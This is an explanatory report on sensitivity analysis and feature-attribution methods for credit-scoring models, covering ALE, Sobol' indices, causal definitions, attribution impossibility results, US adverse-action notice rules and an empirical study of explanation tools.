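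Varying an input across its whole range may create some cases unlike anyone in the data, such as a person with a very high income and a tiny credit limit. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of this problem by changing the input only slightly. The analyst divides the input's range into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of cases. For each case, the analyst sets the input to the lower and then the upper end of its interval, then averages the differences in output within each interval. Adding up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest produces the curve.

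Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, compared partial dependence and ALE on 200 simulated cases with two nearly identical inputs. The partial dependence curves for a decision tree were badly wrong because they relied on combinations of inputs absent from the data, while the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects. ALE also takes less computation because it needs only two model runs per case, instead of one for every value tested.

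Both kinds of curve are flat for X₂ and X₃ because averaging cancels the interaction, as it does in the first-order index. The table compares the methods on the small model and shows how many model runs each would need for a model with 200 inputs, assuming 10 Morris trajectories, 1,000 cases for every other method and 50 values for each partial dependence curve.

| Method | Result for X₁ | Result for X₂ and X₃ | Runs for 200 inputs |
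|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, mean effect | 1 | 0 | 2,010 |
| Morris, mean absolute effect | 1 | 0.8 | Same runs |
| First-order Sobol' index | 0.5 | 0 | 202,000 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.5 | 0.5 | Same runs |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 201,000 |
| Partial dependence | Rising line | Flat line | 10,000,000 |
| ALE | Rising line | Flat line | 400,000 |

Apley recommends plotting pairs of inputs when interactions are strong, but 200 inputs form 19,900 pairs. Zhu and Apley offer a statistic for how much of a model's behaviour the single-input and paired-input plots capture together. If it is well below 1, the model contains interactions among three or more inputs that these plots cannot show. They also propose an importance score based on ALE. In their tests, it ranked inputs much as permutation importance and Shapley values did when the inputs were mildly correlated, and more reliably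 when they were strongly correlated.

### Extreme values and stable regions

Random samples contain few extreme cases, so validators also run stress tests, setting inputs to the ends of their ranges and checking that the output is still plausible. Testing every combination of lowest and highest values takes 1,024 runs for 10 inputs and more than a million for 20. When there are too many combinations to test, it is sensible to choose ones that could occur in a bad year, such as a fall in income together with maxed-out credit cards.

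The test should also include values that the developers never intended. Suppose the example lender's database records an unknown payment history as M = −1. The formula then scores that applicant 12 points lower than someone with a clean record and the same utilisation, so missing data lowers the estimated risk. Testing only complete records would not reveal this problem.

Validators may also want to map where a model behaves acceptably. In Monte Carlo filtering, which Scholbeck and colleagues list among the established methods, the analyst runs the model on many random cases and sorts them by whether the output falls inside a chosen region. The analyst then compares the two groups to see which inputs distinguish acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour.

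For the example lender, "acceptable" could mean that moving utilisation up or down by one percentage point changes the score by less than 5 points. If utilisation is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and half of the applicants have missed two payments and the rest none, about 100 of 10,000 random applicants would fail the test. All of them would have two missed payments and utilisation between 79% and 81%, so the test locates the threshold without anyone reading the formula.

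A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because it can miss rare failures. If a model fails on one case in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of missing every failure. Running more cases reduces that chance, and so does sampling more heavily where screening has already found large or erratic effects.

### What validators find

An effect with the wrong sign is one of the easiest faults to recognise. If the estimated risk falls as missed payments rise, either someone has coded the input backwards or the model has learned an odd pattern from its training data. A curve shows the average direction of an effect, and comparing the Morris mean effect with the mean absolute effect shows whether that direction ever reverses. If the two are equal in size, the effect had the same sign everywhere the analyst measured it.

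An input with a total index of zero has no effect on the output over the tested range, so the firm can consider dropping it and no longer collecting the data. The analysis may also show that the model depends heavily on an input that everyone thought irrelevant. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) note in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that such a finding can reveal an unexpected feature of the system or a mistake in the code, and that analysts rarely run a global analysis without finding errors in the model.

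Interactions show up as a gap between the total and first-order indices, but a small gap can hide a large jump in some applicants' scores. In the lender's population just described, missed payments alone account for 56% of the variance in scores, utilisation alone for 40%, and their interaction for only 5%. Yet the interaction comes from a surcharge that adds 20 points to the scores of one applicant in ten. A validator who read only the indices might decide the interaction was too minor to investigate, and an applicant whose score included the surcharge would learn almost nothing about her own score from them.

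All these results depend on the ranges and distributions the analyst assigns to the inputs. If X₁ in the small model had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its total index would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and those of X₂ and X₃ would each fall to 0.2, even though the model itself was unchanged. A lender that ranks its model's inputs using last year's applicants may therefore get a different ranking if it repeats the test after it starts advertising to students.

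Anything the analyst holds fixed also goes untested, including the choice of training data and the type of model. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest treating the whole process of building a model as the system under study. A firm could then vary the training settings, retrain the model and see how much its predictions and their explanations change. This needs the developer's cooperation, so the buyer of a finished model usually can't do it.

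### How often analysts get it wrong

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017, across 19 subject areas, and found that 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly, usually because they changed one input at a time in a nonlinear model. The percentage depends on how reviewers treat papers that leave the method or the model's linearity unclear. In the study's 2017 preprint, 57 papers (20%) were clearly at fault, but the share rose to 65% if the 125 unclear papers were included.

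The preprint found that one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis was more common than global methods in both finance and medicine. Of 18 papers in economics and finance, 8 used one-at-a-time analysis and 5 used global methods, although 16 of the models were clearly non-linear. In medicine, 30 of 64 papers used one-at-a-time analysis and 26 used global methods. These academic papers cover many kinds of mathematical model, so they are only indirect evidence of how banks and hospitals test their own models.

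Economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean what Saltelli and colleagues call uncertainty analysis, which measures how much an output could vary but doesn't identify the inputs responsible. Saltelli and colleagues found 24 papers that contained only uncertainty analysis. A reviewer who sees "sensitivity analysis completed" in a firm's file should check which of the two the firm did.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why poor practice persists. Global methods require statistical training, and moving many inputs together is more likely to make a model crash. One-at-a-time results are also easier to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. Finally, testing a model honestly can produce an inconveniently wide range of outputs, which tempts modellers to narrow the input ranges until the results look better. They propose sensitivity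 auditing, in which a reviewer checks whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges to reach a desired result. The firm has to record each range and its reasons for choosing it so that the reviewer can do this.

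## What a change in output does and does not show about its cause

If lowering an applicant's utilisation reduces her risk score, the analyst has learned that the model's output responds to utilisation in her case. But utilisation may not be why the lender refused her, even if every measurement is correct.

### Three claims about one input

"Utilisation is why" can mean that the model responded to utilisation, that utilisation predicts default, or that high utilisation causes default. Changing the input and rerunning the model tests only whether the model responds to it. A lender tests whether utilisation predicts default by comparing past borrowers' utilisation with whether they repaid. To test whether it causes default, the lender would have to change real people's utilisation and see whether fewer of them defaulted.

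One claim can be true of an applicant when the other is false. Suppose the applicant from the earlier example, who uses 90% of her limit and has missed two payments, owes 900 euros on a limit of 1,000. If the bank doubles her limit, she still owes 900 euros, but her utilisation drops to 45% and her score drops from 81 to 47.5, which is low enough to get the loan.

A model can even respond to an input that does not predict default. Suppose default depends only on long-term debt, but the lender's data show only total debt and holiday spending, which is unrelated to default. The best model subtracts holiday spending from total debt to recover long-term debt, so with total debt held fixed, another 500 euros of holiday spending lowers the estimated risk. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such an input a suppressor variable and lists Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance among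 the methods that assign it importance. These methods describe the model correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that people who spend more on holidays are less likely to default.

An input can also predict an outcome without causing it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, imagine a diagnostic model whose explanation points to the patient's age when the real cause is smoking, which the data do not record. Changing the model's inputs cannot reveal an unrecorded cause like this.

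An applicant who asks why she was refused needs the claim about how the model responds, because the lender acted on the model's output. The claims about prediction and causation matter more to someone who asks whether the lender should use a particular input at all. But even the claim about the model can be hard to establish.

### When either cause is enough

Suppose another lender gives every applicant 20 points, adds 40 if U is above 0.8 or M is at least 2, and refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with U = 0.9 and M = 2 scores 60. Setting U to 0.3 leaves her at 60, because her missed payments still add the 40 points. Setting M to 0 also leaves her at 60, because her utilisation still adds them. Changing both brings her down to 20 and gets her the loan. A test that changes one input at a time would show no effect from either, although together they decide the case.

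Lawyers have the same difficulty with the "but-for" test. Halpern (2015) states the test in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, where A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Resetting one input and rerunning the model applies this test to a score. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) show how the test fails when two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and either match is enough to burn it down. The forest would still burn if one match were removed, so neither arsonist counts as a cause under the test.

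Halpern and Pearl's solution is to ask whether the outcome would depend on the event in some other situation, which they call a contingency. If the second arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would have depended on the first arsonist's match, so that match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Further conditions rule out contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. By this definition, the refused borrower's utilisation and missed payments are both causes, because the refusal would depend on either one if the other were not a problem.

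Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. With missed payments held at two, changing utilisation makes no difference, so neither input is a cause by itself. The pair is the cause, and each input is part of it. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies this version to neural networks. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the idea behind such definitions as a but-for test that applies once some suitable condition holds.

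A lender can't look up the correct definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

Which input caused an output can also depend on the steps between them. In one of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suppose the lender's program checks utilisation first and checks missed payments only if utilisation is low. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but the program never checked this applicant's missed payments. If the analysis includes the order of the checks, utilisation alone caused the surcharge, just as Suzy's rock alone broke the bottle. A program that checked missed payments first would give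 every applicant the same scores, so changing the inputs could not reveal which program the lender uses.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. It refuses Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender would not get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit and refuse her. Changing only her credit would not either, because the bank would still reject her as a woman. SHAP tends to attribute the refusal about equally to gender and credit. Urbaniak and colleagues attribute it to her gender, because the bank never checked her credit. Their method holds fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, and under that condition she would have got the loan if she were a man.

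The method estimates its scores by sampling, so it can handle much larger models than an exhaustive search for causes can. However, it needs a causal model of how the bank reaches its decisions. Someone who could only submit test applications would find that the bank lends only to men with good credit. They couldn't tell whether the bank checks gender or credit first, because either order gives the same results. A log of the checks the bank ran on Alice's application would show which came first.

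When the analyst has only the model's outputs, the best response to redundant causes is to change several inputs together. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick) measures the joint influence of sets of inputs for this reason. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) builds on a measure called responsibility. For each input, the analyst finds the smallest number of other inputs, k, that must change before this one becomes decisive. The input's responsibility is 1/(1 + k). An input that can reverse the decision by itself has a responsibility of 1, while utilisation and missed payments each have 1/2 here. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that an analyst can apply this measure without knowing how the model works internally.

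The search can be long, because a model with 250 inputs has 31,125 pairs and about 2.6 million groups of three, and each group may have many values to try. Some changes that would change the decision are poor explanations of it. Bertossi and colleagues imagine a refused customer who would have got the loan if she had been born in Luxembourg, because the bank once approved someone from there who was otherwise identical to her. Their score gives this change little weight because most customers like her were refused wherever they were born.

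Shapley values give 20 points each to the applicant's utilisation and missed payments, so they at least show that both mattered. But they would be the same for a model that added 20 points separately for each problem. Under that model, fixing either problem would bring her score down to 40 and get her the loan, whereas the actual rule requires her to fix both.

### Inputs that move together

Suppose a lender gets utilisation figures from two credit agencies, U from one and V from the other, which are equal for every applicant. Model A calculates the score as 10 + 30U and model B calculates it as 10 + 30V, so both give every real applicant the same score. An analyst could tell the models apart by taking an applicant with U = V = 0.9 and lowering only U to 0.3. Model A's score would fall by 18 points and model B's would stay the same. Both results are correct, but no real applicant has U =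 0.3 and V = 0.9.

Unrealistic cases cause more trouble for models learned from data, because the training data contain no such cases and so do little to determine how the model handles them. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records gender would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

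Hooker and Mentch measured how correlated inputs distort permutation importance, using simulated data with ten inputs whose true effects they knew. When two of the inputs were strongly correlated, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked that pair above three other inputs with the same effect, and often above an input with a larger effect. Without the correlation, the ranking was right, and for a linear model it was right in both cases. They also tested real data on bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it and reused the same model, but quite unimportant when they trained a new model on the shuffled data.

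One alternative is conditional perturbation, which changes an input only to values that occur alongside the person's other inputs. Another is to change correlated inputs as a group. A conditional version of Shapley values estimates the missing inputs from the known ones. The table shows each method's result for the applicant with U = V = 0.9, compared with a utilisation of 0.3. For the conditional Shapley values, 0.3 is the population average.

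| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change one input alone | U 18, V 0 | U 0, V 18 |
| Conditional perturbation | U 0, V 0 | U 0, V 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | U 9, V 9 | U 9, V 9 |
| Change both together | 18 for the pair | 18 for the pair |

Conditional perturbation shows no effect because U can take only one value once V is known. This avoids testing applicants who could not exist, but it wrongly implies that neither input matters, as the one-at-a-time test did with redundant causes. Conditional Shapley values attribute half the effect to V in model A, even though the model never uses V. Changing both inputs together gives the right answer for any real applicant whose utilisation changes, but does not show which figure the model uses.

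Only the unrealistic test, which changes one figure and holds the other fixed, shows which input the model uses. This could matter a great deal if one input were a legitimate measure of risk and the other a close stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. A supervisor checking whether the model uses the forbidden input would want this test, even though it describes people who do not exist. An applicant who wants to know what paying down her card would do needs the test that changes both figures.

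The alternatives are also harder to carry out. Conditional perturbation needs a statistical model of how the inputs depend on one another, and retraining needs access to the training data. Hooker and Mentch found that both methods understate the importance of correlated inputs relative to their true effects. Grouping requires someone to decide which inputs belong together, and a firm could hide a troublesome input in a large group.

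Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three further methods, including a restricted form of ALE plot, and report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Reducing extrapolation should make importance rankings more reliable when inputs are correlated but still vary somewhat separately. The methods cannot help with U and V, because no set of real applicants contains information that would separate the two.

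### When methods and models disagree

For the applicant whose high utilisation and missed payments each trigger the surcharge, resetting one input at a time gives each input an effect of 0. LIME, with the quarter weights from the earlier example, gives each input 8 points, and Shapley values give each 20. Adding one problem at a time to a borrower with U = 0.3 and M = 0 gives each an effect of 40. All four results are for the same applicant, model and reference case.

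For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. Krishna and colleagues called for principled measures to help practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model's prediction about one person's income. A version of SHAP assigned a large share of the importance to the first of the 12 inputs, while a method called DiCE assigned the most to the ninth.

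DiCE produces counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Even explanations from one method can conflict. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. All of them could be true, since there may be many ways to turn a refusal into an approval.

A defender of these methods can reply that they address different questions, so their results can differ without any being wrong. This reply is good if the firm says which question it is answering. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things but see no principled reason for a firm to report one rather than another.

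*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, which would leave firms with fewer conflicting explanations to choose between. However, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two methods that both rely on unrealistic cases can make the same mistake.

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Suppose 20 of a lender's 100 past borrowers defaulted. A rule that refuses people with credit utilisation above 80% would have caught 17 of them and wrongly refused 3 good borrowers. A rule that refuses people with at least two missed payments would have done equally well, so each rule is right about 94 borrowers. Both rules would refuse an applicant with high utilisation and two missed payments, but paying down her card would get her a loan only under the utilisation rule.

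Bordt and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a person. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for a model made of many decision trees also worked for logistic regression.

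Even models of the same type can have different attributions. *Signal or noise?* trained neural networks to classify electrocardiograms, using the same data but different random seeds. All the networks were accurate, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The lender can fairly say that it has to explain only the model it used, and doing so is enough to support a claim about how that model responds. But if the lender could just as well have used the other rule, its explanation does not show that utilisation makes this applicant a worse risk than her missed payments do. If she asks why the lender uses the rule it does, whoever chose that rule has to answer.

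*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, meaning very highly correlated, no ranking of inputs taken from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. For example, a faithful ranking puts U above V for model A and V above U for model B, but a stable ranking must be the same for both because the models are equally good, and a complete ranking cannot contain ties. Averaging attributions over many models gives a more stable result, but the average no longer describes the particular model used to refuse the applicant.

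### From an attribution to a prediction

Suppose the applicant has one model and one attribution, which gives 18 points to her utilisation. She wants to know whether cutting utilisation from 0.9 to 0.7 would lower her score. The table shows three models in which utilisation contributes to the score separately from everything else. The reference case has a utilisation of 0.3.

| How the score depends on utilisation | Points at 0.3 | Points at 0.7 | Points at 0.9 | Attribution | Effect of cutting to 0.7 |
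|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 9 | 21 | 27 | 18 | 6 points lower |
| Rises, then levels off | 9 | 27 | 27 | 18 | No change |
| Rises, then falls | 9 | 33 | 27 | 18 | 6 points higher |

The attribution is 18 in every row because it compares the applicant only with the reference case. It contains no information about what happens at 0.7.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. The theorem makes two assumptions:

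1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the gap between the case's output and the average output over the reference population. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate parts, its attributions are the sums of the attributions for those parts. SHAP has both properties.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the case can vary independently of its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

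Now suppose someone uses the attribution to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the case, such as "cutting utilisation to 0.7 would lower the score" and "it would not". Sensitivity is the probability that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability that she rejects it when it is false. Both are calculated for the model that makes her rule perform worst. The theorem's conclusion is:

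Sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

In the worst case, the attribution is no better than tossing a coin, which would score 1/2 on each, for a total of 1.

This result concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be informative for some models a lender might use. It does not apply if the lender is known to use a linear model. In a linear model, an attribution of 18 for a difference of 0.6 in utilisation means 30 points per unit everywhere, so cutting utilisation by 0.2 would lower the score by 6. The result also does not rule out using the model's slope at the applicant's exact position to predict the effect of a very small change.

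The theorem also does not apply to running the model directly on chosen inputs. An analyst who wants to know the output at a utilisation of 0.7 can set that value and run the model once. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, because running the model repeatedly can then do better than many complicated attribution methods. But the earlier difficulties remain. With the either-or rule, changing utilisation alone would correctly show no change in output, and the analyst would still have to think of changing missed payments as well.

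### Explanations from an interested party

The discussion so far has assumed that the analyst is trying to find the right answer. Bordt and colleagues ask what happens when the firm providing the explanation has an interest in the result. They call a setting cooperative when everyone wants the same thing, as when developers look for faults in their own model. A refused loan is adversarial, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, and the bank would prefer an explanation she cannot challenge.

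A bank can influence an explanation by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. In a simple example with two groups of people, switching the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost the entire attribution from one input to the other. Each choice may be defensible, so the bank can select a favourable explanation without reporting any false numbers. Researchers have also shown that firms can deliberately make explanations misleading.

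An outsider may find it hard to tell a good explanation from a worthless one. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to 96% accuracy on breast cancer data, then trained the same type of classifier on random labels, which contain nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to distinguish.

They argue that a complicated opaque model's decision generally has no unique true reason. The either-or rule supports part of this, since even people who can see the whole formula can disagree about whether utilisation, missed payments or only the pair caused the refusal. But some statements about the applicant are still true or false. She would get the loan if both inputs changed, but not if only one did. A bank that told her to pay down her card and reapply would therefore be misinforming her, whatever theory of causation it preferred.

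A supervisor could fix the explanation method, settings and reference data before the bank sees any results, which would stop the bank from choosing a new method for each awkward case. But Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify a single correct set of choices, and the bank would still choose its model. They instead advise an outside examiner to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. An examiner has to run the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and if she can run it, she can design her own tests, such as comparing approval rates across groups in data she has chosen. Bordt and colleagues leave open how many of the legally relevant properties such tests can establish.

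## Turning sensitivities into the reasons given to an applicant

A US lender that refuses an application has to give reasons, however complicated its model is. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The statement of reasons must include the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot just say that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards.

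### What the notice must contain

The official commentary on this rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires accurate reasons but little detail. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't omit a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help her. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

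The applicant from the earlier example, who uses 90% of her credit limit and has missed two payments, could therefore receive a notice that lists only card utilisation and missed payments. The lender would not have to mention the extra 20-point penalty for having both problems, or the score she needed. To write this notice, the lender needs a ranked list of inputs, which attribution methods produce.

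The accuracy requirement rules out some attributions. Conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for an input the model never uses, and the lender could not lawfully give that input as a reason.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the lender must state what the employee relied on. If the lender refuses her under an automatic rule, for example because she has been bankrupt, it must state that factor. Running the scoring model again would produce a plausible list of inputs, but those inputs would not be the reasons for the refusal. The lender therefore needs a record of the decision to show which stage produced it.

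A lender can't copy the explanation that comes with a credit agency's score, either. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes lenders disclose up to four key factors that lowered a credit score they used, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept those factors as reasons for the refusal, because the lender's decision is separate from the agency's score.

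### Ranking the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors on which she falls furthest short. The average can be for applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the passing mark, or for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either.

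The two methods can give different results. In the example model, a higher score means higher risk, so the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's points are furthest above average. Excluding the surcharge, she has 27 points for utilisation and 24 for missed payments. Suppose applicants who narrowly got a loan averaged 0.5 for utilisation and two missed payments, while all applicants averaged 0.6 and half a missed payment.

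| Comparison group | Average points for utilisation | Her excess | Average points for missed payments | Her excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly approved applicants | 15 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| All applicants | 18 | 9 | 6 | 18 |

The applicant's only problem is utilisation when she is compared with people who narrowly got a loan, but her bigger problem is missed payments when she is compared with everyone. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the law lets the lender choose. With only two inputs, the lender could list both, but with hundreds of inputs and room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors she hears about.

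Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points, as in a scorecard such as SCHUFA's new one. That assumption fails for the example model's surcharge, which depends on a combination of two inputs, and for an opaque model with thousands of such combinations. A lender with an opaque model must first divide the score among the inputs, using something like Shapley values. It must then defend that division as "substantially similar" to a method designed for models whose scores did not need to be divided this way.

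### Withdrawn guidance and amended rules

The CFPB once told lenders more explicitly, in *Circular 2022-03* (2022), that they could not excuse a failure to give accurate reasons by saying their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. In a note, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that rely on them must still be able to validate their accuracy.

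The CFPB publishes a sample notice that lenders can use to state their principal reasons, and proper use of it satisfies the rule. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the sample list if it did not accurately reflect their actual reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents covered by its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

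The withdrawal left the Act, the regulation and the official commentary in place. None of them makes an exception for complex models, so a court could reach the circular's main conclusion from the regulation alone. The explicit instruction to validate post hoc explanations is gone, but a lender that has never checked its explanation method would still struggle to show that its notices accurately describe the factors it scored.

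The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change the duty to give reasons. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule published on 22 April covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amended regulation no longer recognises liability for disparate impact under ECOA. A second rule, issued on 1 May, removed the reasons for denial from the data on small-business loans that lenders must collect and report to the government. It does not cover notices to applicants.

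The April rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair housing groups and two firms that analyse lending models for discrimination have challenged it in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. If the challenge fails, lenders will still have to tell each refused applicant the principal reasons, but will face less federal pressure to find out whether those reasons affect one group more than others.

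### Do the tools find the right inputs?

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested whether explanation tools can identify the inputs behind a refusal. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, collaborated on the study with researchers at Stanford University. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, and kept the companies' individual results anonymous.

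The data came from a national credit agency and covered 2009 to 2017. The researchers selected more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, then trained four models to predict who would default on a card within two years of opening a new one. Two fairly simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs each. Two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), used all 652. The complex models were more accurate. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, XGBoost rated the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

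The researchers counted applicants as refused if their predicted probability of default was above 10%. They gave the companies 3,000 applicants whose XGBoost predictions were above this cutoff and asked for the four inputs that best explained each refusal. Five companies completed this task, and the researchers added four open-source versions.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests to check the answers. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with similar values for the four named inputs and checked whether the model would refuse that person too. If the model would approve the neighbour, something other than the four inputs must have mattered.

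The perturbation test changed the four inputs and ran the model again. It moved each numerical input by one standard deviation, a measure of spread, in the direction that should lower the risk, while keeping it within the range of the data. The main version also flipped every yes-or-no input and gave every categorical input a random new value, even though some of these changes could raise the risk. A second version made only favourable changes and gave similar results.

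For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests on randomly chosen inputs. In the perturbation test, they also tried the inputs most correlated with the ones each tool had picked. The table shows average results for SHAP tools that picked the four inputs that most raised the applicant's risk, for LIME tools, and for random inputs.

| Model and method | Neighbours the model would approve | Change in default probability | Applicants approved after the change |
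|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | 4 points lower | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | 1 point higher | 3% |
| Complex models, random inputs | 33% | No change | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | 7 points lower | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | 12 points lower | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random inputs | 27% | 1 point higher | 2% |

On the complex models, all four SHAP tools beat both the random and the correlated inputs. LIME was little better than chance, beating random and correlated inputs each only 56% of the time in the perturbation test. On the logistic regression, LIME did much better, and its inputs moved the predictions more than SHAP's did. Blattner and colleagues suggest this may be because LIME relies on a local linear approximation.

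A small choice in how a lender uses SHAP also made a large difference. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether it raised or lowered the risk. Such tools can select an input that counted in the applicant's favour, which makes no sense as a reason for refusal. On the complex models, the worse of the two selected inputs for which the model would have approved 24% of the neighbours, compared with at most 6% for any tool that used only risk-raising effects. The companies' tools did not do significantly better than the open-source ones.

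Someone who resembles a refused applicant on four bad inputs probably resembles her on many related inputs too. The nearest-neighbour test therefore shows that the four inputs are typical of people the model refuses, but not that they alone are responsible. In the other test, changing only the four inputs chosen by the best tool got just 15% of applicants approved. Those inputs were more important than the alternatives the researchers tried, but for most applicants they were only a small part of what kept the prediction above 10%.

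Some of this was due to the study's design. Many of the 3,000 applicants were far from the cut-off, and changing four of 652 inputs can rarely move a prediction far. The benchmarks weren't entirely independent of the tools, because the researchers used SHAP to decide which direction was favourable for the random and correlated inputs. Since the tests only compared tools with each other and with these benchmarks, a tool could perform best without finding the most important inputs.

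### From inputs to reasons

An input such as "change in average retail card balance over 24 months" would mean little to most applicants, so lenders translate inputs into broader reason codes. They often take these from the regulation's sample list, which includes "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Blattner and colleagues could not test this translation because the credit agency required them to hide the names of some inputs from the companies. Their results therefore cover only the process up to that point.

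The SHAP tools agreed more when the researchers grouped the inputs. Before grouping, any two of the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four inputs for the same applicant when explaining the complex models, while two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. After the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balance and credit utilisation, the SHAP tools agreed on about 2.3 out of four. With four categories, based on the type of loan, they agreed on 3.1.

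Some of the original disagreement was trivial. One tool might identify payments that were 30 days late and another payments that were 60 days late, and an applicant would reasonably treat these as the same problem. But broad categories also make chance agreement more likely. Almost all tools would agree on "credit cards" as a reason, but an applicant would learn very little from a notice that gave it.

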